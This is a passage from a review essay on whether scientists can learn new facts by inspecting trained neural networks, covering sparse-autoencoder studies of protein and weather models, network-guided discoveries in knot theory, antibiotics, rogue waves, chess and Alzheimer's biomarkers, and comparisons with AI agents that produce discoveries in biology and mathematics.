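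Some features follow the daily heating of deserts, tropical rainfall or the seasons. Two rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest the model infers the ice from other conditions, but say they have shown only a correlation. Many things in polar regions follow a yearly cycle, so a better test would be whether the features also track the ice in years when there is unusually little of it.

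The researchers looked for a tropical cyclone feature using weather maps on which people had marked the storms. The best single feature identified cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. They then changed this feature's strength by the same percentage at every step of each ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. The forecast hurricane was stronger when they strengthened the feature and weaker when they weakened it. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except that the largest increase, 50 per cent, made it grow without limit.

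They also checked whether the edited storms obeyed physical laws. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward pull of the low pressure should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, f the effect of the Earth's rotation and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take a wind of 40 metres per second at 100 km from the eye. At Ida's latitude, the right-hand side is about 0.016 + 0.003 = 0.019 metres per second squared. If the wind becomes 10 per cent stronger, the pull has to increase by about 19 per cent, so an edit that scaled both by the same amount would break the law. For moderate edits of the cyclone feature, the balance held.

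This is the clearest example here of a model using a feature that has a physical meaning. But MacMillan and Ouellette note that the later layers may have repaired the edited activity. In that case, the balance would show that GraphCast as a whole keeps winds and pressure consistent, and would reveal less about the feature. Meteorologists already knew this law, and MacMillan and Ouellette mention discovering new physics only as a possibility for later work on how features interact.

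Some features followed the pattern of GraphCast's own grid, in which some points have longer connections than others, and had nothing to do with weather. An engineer might want to remove such features, but a meteorologist can't learn anything from them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, asked how GraphCast stores the separate properties of a cyclone. They used 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. To measure how widely a property is spread, they gave each feature a share pᵢ of the total match with that property and calculated

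N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

If ten features match equally well and the rest not at all, N is 10. In the main SAE, N was 18.5 for a storm's position, 59.5 for the pattern of pressure around it, and 703 for its intensity. If information about intensity is really spread over hundreds of features, people will find it hard to extract, and hurricane intensity is a less promising subject for microscope AI than it looked. However, the high N for intensity may be partly due to the measure, which also counts weak matches, and to the coarse ERA5 data that GraphCast learned from.

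Liu, Li and colleagues also compared the best position feature in each layer with the storm's current location and its location six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature fitted the current location at least as well as the later one, and from layer 8 onwards it fitted the later one better. GraphCast seems to move the storm forward about halfway through its computation. The researchers made no edits, so they don't claim that GraphCast relies on these particular features.

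Other groups' work is at an early stage. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, found patterns in GraphCast that resemble humidity and the large waves of mid-latitude weather, and present them as leads for further study. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) introduces an SAE that can represent curved relationships and claims to provide the strongest evidence so far that physically meaningful concepts emerge in learned weather models.

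### How many new facts

The table covers the seven studies that best allow a comparison.

| Study | Model | Known concept recovered | Edited feature changed the prediction | New claim confirmed outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | ESMC-6B | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Liu, Fan and colleagues | ESMFold | Yes | Changed later features | No |
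| Migliorini and colleagues | Boltz-2 | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Szymczak and colleagues | RFdiffusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | GraphCast | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | GraphCast | Yes | Not tested | No |

All seven studies recovered known concepts, and three showed that editing a feature changed the prediction, but none confirmed a new claim about the world. The study in which expert chess players learned concepts from AlphaZero came closer to doing so.

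Zero out of seven is weaker support for the doubt about extraction than it looks, because these studies were mostly designed to show that a method works. None of them tested a new claim in a laboratory, so none had a claim confirmed or refuted there. They show that people can reach the first two outcomes, but not how much new knowledge the models contain.

### Why a feature is hard to trust

An SAE's features depend partly on the random numbers from which its training starts. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five SAEs from different starting points at each layer of GraphCast. At layer 8, the best cyclone feature's typical overlap with the storms ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. In one SAE this overlap was much higher than the next best feature's, and in another the two were almost equal. The broader pattern, in which several features share each property of a storm, appeared in all five. Liu, Li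 and colleagues cite similar variation in language models, including a study by Paulo and Belrose that found different features in SAEs trained on the same data.

A researcher who finds an interesting feature in one SAE therefore can't assume that the model uses that feature. Earlier studies of GraphCast used only one SAE per layer, according to Liu, Li and colleagues.

Feature names cause a different problem, because they come from existing knowledge. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer of ESM-2 and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. This is a reasonable way to pick a good SAE, but it favours familiar concepts. They also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write descriptions of 1,200 features, and the descriptions predicted fairly well how active each feature would be on new proteins. But Claude worked from Swiss-Prot's information about the proteins, so it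 was likely to describe the features in terms biologists already use.

*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations during training so that features match known concepts. This makes the features easier to interpret but probably less likely to reveal anything new. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) instead compares features with the local shape of the protein, which doesn't require anyone to have named a function.

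Controls are also uneven across these studies. MacMillan and Ouellette trained an SAE on an untrained copy of GraphCast and found daily and seasonal rhythms there too, so those rhythms come partly from the weather data, not from what the model learned. The trained model's features looked more like weather, but the researchers compared the two sets of features only by eye. Hu and colleagues didn't test their classifier on ESMC-6B's ordinary activity, so they can't show that splitting that activity into features improved the classifier's accuracy.

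### The delay before anyone looked

The next table shows how long it took for someone to apply an SAE to each of four models. For the first three, it uses the date of journal publication, but preprints describing all three had appeared earlier.

| Model | Release | Routine use | First SAE study | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | March 2023 | Spread gradually, with no clear start | November 2024 | 20 months |
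| GraphCast | November 2023 | At ECMWF from about 2023 to May 2026 | December 2025 | 25 months |
| ESMFold's folding trunk | March 2023 | Spread gradually, with no clear start | October 2026 | 43 months |
| ESMC-6B | January 2026 | Too recent to judge | January 2026 | None |

The date for ESM-2 comes from *InterPLM*. Liu, Fan and colleagues describe their study as the first large-scale study of a folding trunk. Migliorini and colleagues had studied a similar part of Boltz-2 on a smaller scale a few months earlier.

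People didn't wait for an explanation before using these models. ECMWF had been running GraphCast for about two years when MacMillan and Ouellette published their study, and stopped running it five months later. If the purpose of inspection is to decide whether to trust a forecast, the study came too late. The delay matters much less for microscope AI, because a regularity that GraphCast learned about the atmosphere remains true after a forecasting centre retires the model.

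A long delay doesn't show that inspection is difficult, because SAEs were new when the first three models came out and researchers had already looked inside protein models by other methods. *From conservation scores to language models* describes studies of attention in such models. Up to 63 per cent of the strongest attention links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3 per cent expected by chance. According to the review, this doesn't prove that the models rely on structure to make their predictions.

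The first SAE studies of ESM-2 and GraphCast each had only two authors, which suggests that a basic inspection doesn't take many resources. ESMC-6B's developers made their own SAE, so it came out with the model. The delay between a model's release and its first SAE may depend more on who has the time and interest than on how hard the work is. For microscope AI, the time until the first confirmed discovery would be a more useful measure, but these studies don't give that date for any of the four models.

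### Features without a name

Optimists can reply that it is too early to expect discoveries from these tools. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched a large database of scientific papers for machine learning work that mentions "mechanistic interpretability", the branch of interpretability that studies models' internal computations. They found 23 publications for 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The search missed a lot of work because many researchers publish it on blogs, but the field was clearly small.

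Researchers can also point to features that match no known concept. Swiss-Prot's concepts account for fewer than 20 per cent of the features that Simon and Zou found in ESM-2. Some of the others are active consistently across whole families of proteins, and Simon and Zou suggest that these may mark motifs biologists have not yet recognised. Existing lists of motifs are certainly incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short motifs for organisms such as animals and plants held only about 350 by 2025, because finding one by experiment takes so much work.

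This is a good reason not to dismiss unnamed features, but many will turn out to be uninteresting. One of Simon and Zou's unlabelled features detects a type of helix that biologists already know but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Others could be artefacts, like the features that follow GraphCast's grid.

If one in a thousand unnamed features marked something new, a layer of ESM-2 with about 8,000 unnamed features would contain about eight discoveries, a remarkable result for one small model. But a laboratory that picked features at random would have to test about a thousand to find each one. Researchers could shorten the list by keeping only features that reappear in several SAEs, are absent from an untrained copy of the model, and change the model's predictions when edited. None of the seven studies ran all of these checks on its unnamed features.

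## Discoveries made by inspecting a predictor

None of the seven SAE studies confirmed a new claim about the world, but other researchers have reported discoveries they credit to examining a trained network. These range from a theorem about knots to a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease, and they are the best evidence for microscope AI so far. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of each discovery came from inside the model and how well anyone has checked it.

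### Finding the inputs that matter

The knot theorem that Duede discusses is the best-documented case. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the loop is bent. Some invariants, such as the signature, which is a whole number, come from algebra. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) tested a link they suspected between the two kinds by training a network with three hidden layers of 300 units.

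The network received about a dozen geometric invariants, and on knots left out of its training it never missed the signature by more than 2. To see which inputs it depended on, the researchers calculated for each input xᵢ

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that input makes a big difference to the error. Three numbers stood out, and a second network that received only those three did just as well.

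All three describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. Cutting this surface open and flattening it gives a parallelogram. One side runs along the knot and has length λ. The other side goes round the knot, and the complex number μ gives its length and direction. The real and imaginary parts of μ were the other two inputs. After thinking about these quantities and plotting them, the mathematicians combined them into what they called the natural slope:

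slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ · Re(μ) / |μ|².

It measures how far the parallelogram leans. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures for two knots.

| Quantity | Stevedore knot | Knot 12a52 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 3.928 | 27.723 |
| μ | 0.724 + 1.016i | −1.284 + 0.515i |
| Slope | 1.83 | −18.61 |
| Signature (σ) | 0 | −8 |
| Twice the signature | 0 | −16 |

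For the stevedore knot, the slope is 3.928 × 0.724 / (0.724² + 1.016²) ≈ 1.83. For both knots, the slope is within 3 of twice the signature. A straight line fitted to the slope alone predicted the signature as accurately as the original network did.

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap |2σ − slope| never exceeds a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this. They then built about 36,000 unusual knots to try to break the conjecture, and some of them did. To repair it, they used another input with a high rᵢ, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot is narrow somewhere. They proved that the gap is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of this radius. This constant must be at least 0.234, and they think 0.3 may be enough.

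Training took no more than several hours on a machine with one graphics processor. Davies and colleagues don't report how long the mathematicians worked, but their part presumably took longer.

*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result machine learning had produced in its field. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, thinks the network contributed little. It used about 200,000 parameters to find a simple relation among three of twelve inputs, and he argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He admits he is no expert on knots, but his argument is mostly about statistics, and it is convincing. A linear fit to the original measurements might have missed the relation, because the slope divides one quantity by another, but Breiman's random forest, with his method of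 shuffling one input at a time, could well have picked out the same three inputs.

Davis accepts that this objection doesn't apply to the second result in the same paper. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that a certain polynomial can be calculated from a certain graph alone, but the graphs are too big for anyone to develop an intuition for them. The largest in the training data had 362,880 nodes. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph and identified the nodes its predictions were most sensitive to. One type of connection was unexpectedly common among these nodes, although they hadn't given the network the labels that distinguish the types.

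This clue from the network led the experts to split each graph into two parts in a way they hadn't anticipated. They proved that every graph has at least one such split that gives the polynomial through a simple formula. They also conjectured that any split of this kind would work, and found no exception among about 3 million graphs. If true, this would settle the old conjecture.

Asking a similar question about inputs helped chemists find new antibiotics. According to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds for antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells. They trained networks on the results and used the networks to make predictions for about 12 million more compounds. They then searched for the substructures, or groups of connected atoms, that were responsible for high scores. The search trims a molecule in many ways and runs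 the network on what is left, until it finds a small fragment that still scores well.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that this led to a new structural class of compounds that acted against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and worked in infected mice. The result is strong because the evidence from bacteria and mice doesn't depend on the network being right. But the search for substructures uses only the network's scores, not its internal activity.

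Chemists had also found a new antibiotic, halicin, with no explanation at all. They trained a network on 2,335 compounds (*A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*) and used it to screen 107 million molecules (*Antibacterial Drug Discovery*). *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* considers the later method a significant advance because halicin came without a mechanistic explanation. A substructure is only a small part of a mechanistic explanation, though, because it shows which atoms the network associates with killing bacteria but not how the compound kills them. Its main practical benefit is to give chemists a family of related compounds to work on.

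### Turning a network into a formula

Scientists can use a formula more easily than a list of important inputs, because they can compare it with existing theory and work out what it implies in new situations. Symbolic regression is a way to search for one. The program PySR builds many candidate formulas out of variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It keeps the best, alters and recombines them, and repeats. To avoid needlessly long formulas, it scores each one by

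score = gain in accuracy / gain in complexity,

compared with the next simplest candidate. Other programs work differently, as *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Some fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, while AI Feynman uses a neural network to look for properties such as symmetry that let it break the problem into easier ones.

The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows rapidly with their length. With only ten symbols, there are 10¹⁵ strings of fifteen symbols. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) therefore first fitted a neural network to their data, which is much faster, and then searched for a formula to describe only the part of the network that interested them.

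Their data were the real movements of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals over 30 years. For each pair of bodies the network calculated a force. It then computed the acceleration of body i as

aᵢ = (Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ) / mᵢ, with Fᵢⱼ = −Fⱼᵢ,

where Fᵢⱼ is the force on i from j, and mᵢ is a number that training adjusted for each body. These two equations are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the researchers had supplied both. They had not supplied his law of gravity or any of the masses. When they took out the part of the network that computes forces and ran PySR on 500 of its outputs, the best formula was Newton's law of gravity. They used this formula to estimate the masses again and got nearly perfect values.

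The formula also predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network it was extracted from, so extracting it would have helped even a team that wanted only good forecasts. In most of the controlled tests, by contrast, the more accurate predictor matched the physics less closely.

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits gave a different wrong formula for each sample of solar systems. Lemos and colleagues succeeded partly because they had designed one component to act as a force, so they knew which part to inspect and what it represented. They accept that discovering a theory requires some assumptions. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) likewise built in physical assumptions to recover an old result about the Moon. A scientist studying something unfamiliar may not know which assumptions to build in.

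Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023), in *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, used the same approach to find a new formula. A rogue wave is more than twice as high as the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. The researchers had records of 1.4 billion waves from 158 buoys along American coasts. They listed the suspected causes of rogue waves, then trained 24 small networks on different selections of sea conditions. Most of these networks had separate branches for different groups of conditions and added up the branches' outputs, so people could study each branch on its own.

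To check whether a network had found real causes, they retrained it on particular kinds of data, such as winter waves or waves in shallow water. If it had, its predictions should hardly have changed. The more accurate networks tended to change more, so the researchers chose a compromise. PySR then turned this network into a formula for the probability that a wave is a rogue:

P = exp(−12 + 3.8r − ½ ln s + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε/(Dw)).

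Here r is the correlation between crests and troughs, s the spread of wave directions in radians, ε the steepness, D the depth relative to the wavelength, and w a measure of how the energy is distributed over frequencies. In one of the most dangerous seas they considered, r is 0.88, s is 0.227, ε is 0.008, D is 0.6 and w is 0.14. The exponent is then about −8.02, so about one wave in 3,000 is a rogue.

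The first part, −12 + 3.8r, is close to the −12 + 4r that follows from existing theory, which the researchers hadn't given to the network. The term for wave directions is the part most like a discovery, because it has no direct counterpart in existing quantitative theory. But it can't be exactly right, because it grows without limit as the waves line up in one direction. The researchers also warn that √ε may reflect a fault in the buoys' sensors.

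On buoys left out of training, the formula predicted rogue waves better than current theories did in every type of sea except one shallow-water type. The network did slightly better than the formula. Training and checking all 24 networks took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, or about 40 minutes each. Häfner and colleagues chose the final formula by hand and required steepness to appear in at least two terms, because they believed it acted in several ways. Their prior knowledge therefore affected the formula as well as the network.

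Symbolic regression can work without a neural network. *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* (2024) applied it to simulated waves and found a new equation for how the sea's surface moves, including when a wave breaks.

### Reading the internal activity

Two projects worked directly with a large model's internal activity, which is closer to what Olah had in mind. The first studied AlphaZero, which is an agent rather than a pure predictor. Its network predicts good moves and the likely result of the game, and a search uses these predictions to explore possible lines of play.

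Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They compared the line it preferred in a position with lines it had rejected, and recorded a layer's activity along each. If zₜ⁺ is the activity at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activity at the same step of a rejected one, they looked for the simplest direction v with

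v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step.

A direction like this may represent whatever made the preferred line better, but many such directions represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore trained an earlier version of the network on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest, which the activity from human games could account for about as well as the activity from AlphaZero's own games, and were left with fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates.

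Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles at each stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

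In one of the concepts, White provokes a pawn move that weakens the cover around Black's king. Because of this weakness, it is later worth it for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Provoking weaknesses is an old idea, but players rarely give up a queen for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

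The improvement is encouraging, but the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues had checked that the student network learned more from the chosen positions than from random ones, but they didn't repeat this comparison with the players. Grandmasters might improve after studying AlphaZero's analysis of any difficult positions. The players also never saw the directions. They learned from positions, moves and calculations, which are all outputs, and the researchers used inspection only to choose the examples. This supports Segerie's view that the work is closer to a study of behaviour than to a microscope.

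The second project, on Alzheimer's disease, comes closest to the original proposal. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dead cells. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on such fragments and other human DNA. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, examined the model and described the work in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

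The researchers expected the classifier to rely on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's disease. Probes showed that Pleiades represented both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments. But when the researchers trained an SAE and traced which features affected the diagnosis, nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

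To test the idea without Pleiades, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They chose the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that were most consistently useful across repeated resampling of the 81 people. They then tried a simple classifier on 25 people from a separate study. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
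|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With 25 people, the intervals are too wide to show that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges this and adds that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. It says validation in larger groups is under way. No independent group appears to have confirmed the result. Goodfire nevertheless calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page. That claim is too strong for a pilot study.

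### Whether the outputs would have been enough

The cases differ most in how much the researchers needed access to the model's internals.

| Case | Model | Built to be inspected | What experts already had | Could outputs have served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knots | About 200,000 parameters | No | A suspicion that some link existed | Probably |
| Graphs and polynomials | Small network for graphs | No, but fitted to known algorithms | A 40-year-old conjecture | Possibly, with much more computation |
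| Antibiotics | Group of networks for molecules | No | Many tested compounds | Yes, the search used only scores |
| Rogue waves | About 80 neurons | Yes | A list of likely causes | Yes, for fitting the formula |
| Planets | Three layers of 128 units | Yes | The answer | Not easily, because the forces were internal |
| Chess | AlphaZero | No | Centuries of chess theory | Perhaps; nobody compared |
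| Alzheimer's disease | 7 billion parameters | No | Evidence about methylation | Perhaps, by testing lengths directly |

Researchers obtained the clearest formulas from small networks they had designed to yield them. But microscope AI would be most valuable for large general models, because they may have learned things nobody thought to design for. So far the evidence from such models consists of a small study of chess players and an unconfirmed pilot.

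Inspecting a model could still save work even where its outputs would have been enough in principle. If none of the 2,478 measurements of fragment length had anything to do with Alzheimer's disease, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would still flag about 124 of them. Testing every other property of DNA that might matter would produce many more false leads, and no laboratory could follow them all up. If researchers can learn from the model's internals which property to try first, they need fewer patients and experiments.

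Prima Mente wanted to inspect the model because it needed a specific claim to test. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* explains that Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate particular biomarkers and seek approval from American regulators. Although this is Goodfire's account of its own customer, it is a useful example of revealed preference, because Prima Mente chose inspection even though it already had the model's weights and predictions.

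### The attempts nobody reports

Nobody knows how many other teams have looked inside a predictor and found nothing, because journals and companies have little reason to publish such failures. Suppose researchers make 100 attempts and 10 succeed. If 90 per cent of the successes are published but only 10 per cent of the failures are, readers will see nine of each and conclude that extraction works half the time, when it works a tenth of the time. Readers can't estimate the success rate at all from a collection that contains only successes.

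Davis raised a version of this problem about the work on graphs by Davies and colleagues, who had tried several ways of presenting the graphs to their network. He wanted to know how many they had tried and how many had worked. Some teams report these numbers. Häfner and colleagues list all 24 of their networks, and Schut and colleagues state how many concepts they discarded. These figures show how much a team tried within a successful project, but not how many projects failed.

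Projects announced before they have results are more informative than those announced afterwards, because outsiders can later count the ones that produced nothing. Goodfire has announced such a project with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to search genomics models for patterns such as new disease biomarkers.

Unreported failures matter much less for some of these discoveries than for others. The knot theorem has a proof, which is valid however many other networks yielded no insight, and the antibiotics killed bacteria in mice. The Alzheimer's result is more vulnerable because it rests on statistics from 25 people. If 20 teams each tested a worthless signal in a group that small, and each had a 2.5 per cent chance of a score whose confidence interval lay entirely above the level expected from guessing, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one team got a publishable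 result.

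## AI agents as a rival to inspection and as a means of doing it

Hubinger and Olah doubted that people using microscope AI could keep up with an AI agent. AlphaFold, GNoME and the weather models can't test this because they only return predictions. But in 2026, two AI companies published scientific results that their systems had produced largely by themselves. The results came with proofs or written reports, so people may be able to learn from an agent what they would otherwise have to extract from a network. Segerie had expected general-purpose AI to make microscope AI obsolete in this way.

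### A pattern in viral DNA

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports the first result from a biology laboratory that Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude, set up that spring. The laboratory's scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

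Biologists already knew the enzyme. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the claimed discovery is the repeats and a second protein beside them. Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work, and the company says early experiments suggest the system could be programmable, like CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and the results came out as a preprint without peer review.

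Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, provides the best outside support for the finding, though he disputes how Anthropic made it. He says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that either his material somehow reached the model through training or people gave the search more prior knowledge and direction than Anthropic's account suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, and he doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work.

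If Mestre is right, the pattern is probably real, because two groups have described it, but it is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone. It also doesn't test microscope AI, because neither group learned anything by looking inside a model.

The agents also didn't explain what they found. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results don't give a mechanistic picture of what is happening. The agents' report is more like an unnamed feature from a sparse autoencoder, a regularity that somebody now has to test in a laboratory. An advantage over such a feature is that anyone can confirm the repeats by looking at the DNA.

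### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

Agents have done better in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or major progress on, ten long-standing problems. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found all the arguments, using computation that would cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for another model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model also rewrote each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

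A system that only solves the problems it is given can still choose which lines of argument to pursue, though it isn't an agent in the full sense. Gwern expected that kind of choice to make agents more intelligent than tools.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each group answers one problem, the model produced results for about one problem in eleven. Hardly anyone has published a comparable figure for inspection projects. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica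 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Much of the collection still needs checking. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, whereas The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) cites a count by The Economist of only 127 papers. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs, which may explain part of the difference. Even with a Lean proof, people still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the one the manuscript claims to prove.

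Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

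As with the enzyme, there is a dispute about whose ideas the model used. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that OpenAI drew on their work for the solution, and OpenAI denies it.

Even if many of the results turn out to contain errors or borrowed ideas, this is the best evidence so far for the doubt about performance. The most successful inspection project in mathematics, by Davies and colleagues, produced two theorems with the help of experts who already suspected where to look. OpenAI's model produced hundreds of results, some of which a computer has checked. But nobody has given the same problem to both an agent and a team using microscope AI, and the problems OpenAI's model worked on suited a system that can work entirely on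 a computer.

Agents may do worse where success depends on judgement. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks AI is better at finding a rare item in a large set than at making imaginative breakthroughs, according to Scripps News. He was commenting on the enzyme search, and his view is an expert's impression, not a test result.

### What an explanation leaves out

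A proof justifies a theorem no matter how somebody found it, and mathematicians can learn from the argument in a manuscript even if it differs from the computation that led the model to it. OpenAI lists five papers that followed from its model's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In one of them, four mathematicians show that another well-known conjecture is false for the real numbers. These papers are evidence against a worry in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, that people may be unable to build on a solution without knowing how the model reached it.

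However, people have to be able to read the argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, an independent advisory group of mathematicians said the release began a process of human understanding rather than completing it. Readers of an agent's explanations therefore have too much to read, which is much the same problem that Greenblatt foresaw for complete explanations of a network.

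Mathematicians also want to know how someone thought of a proof, because the same approach may work elsewhere. Jordana Cepelewicz, maths editor at Quanta Magazine, values problems for the tools and connections that people discover while struggling with them, and complains that AI models "just skip to the end". Peter Woit similarly writes in his blog post *Slopocalypse* that solved problems are only a proxy for the new understanding mathematicians want.

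OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking for each of the ten August results, but reasoning summaries for only ten of the 372 groups in October. These may give readers useful ideas, but they are also outputs, and may not describe the computation that found the proof. If the model has a general strategy that works on many problems, inspection might find it, even though no single proof will include a description of it and the model may be unable to give one.

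A mismatch would matter more in a science without proofs. Goodfire's researchers had expected inspection of the Alzheimer's classifier to point to methylation, but it pointed to fragment length. If they had instead asked an equally skilled language model to explain its diagnoses, it might well have named methylation, because the published literature does. That answer would have sounded right, and they would have gone on to test a signal that did little better than guessing in the follow-up.

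An agent's explanation can replace extraction when people can check it without relying on the model, as they can with a proof. It is a poor replacement when they want to know which regularity makes a model's predictions accurate. AlphaFold and GraphCast can't write explanations, so an agent would have to run experiments on the network to find that regularity.

### Automating the inspection

Agents have begun to do such experiments. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and carries out interpretability research. After a person gives it a goal, one agent proposes hypotheses, a second designs and runs the experiments, and a third checks whether the results are reliable and hold up with other methods, data or models. If they don't, a fourth decides what to revise. The agents can search a database of about 13,000 studies and use code for 32 methods, including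 probes and sparse autoencoders. In the case studies, all four agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

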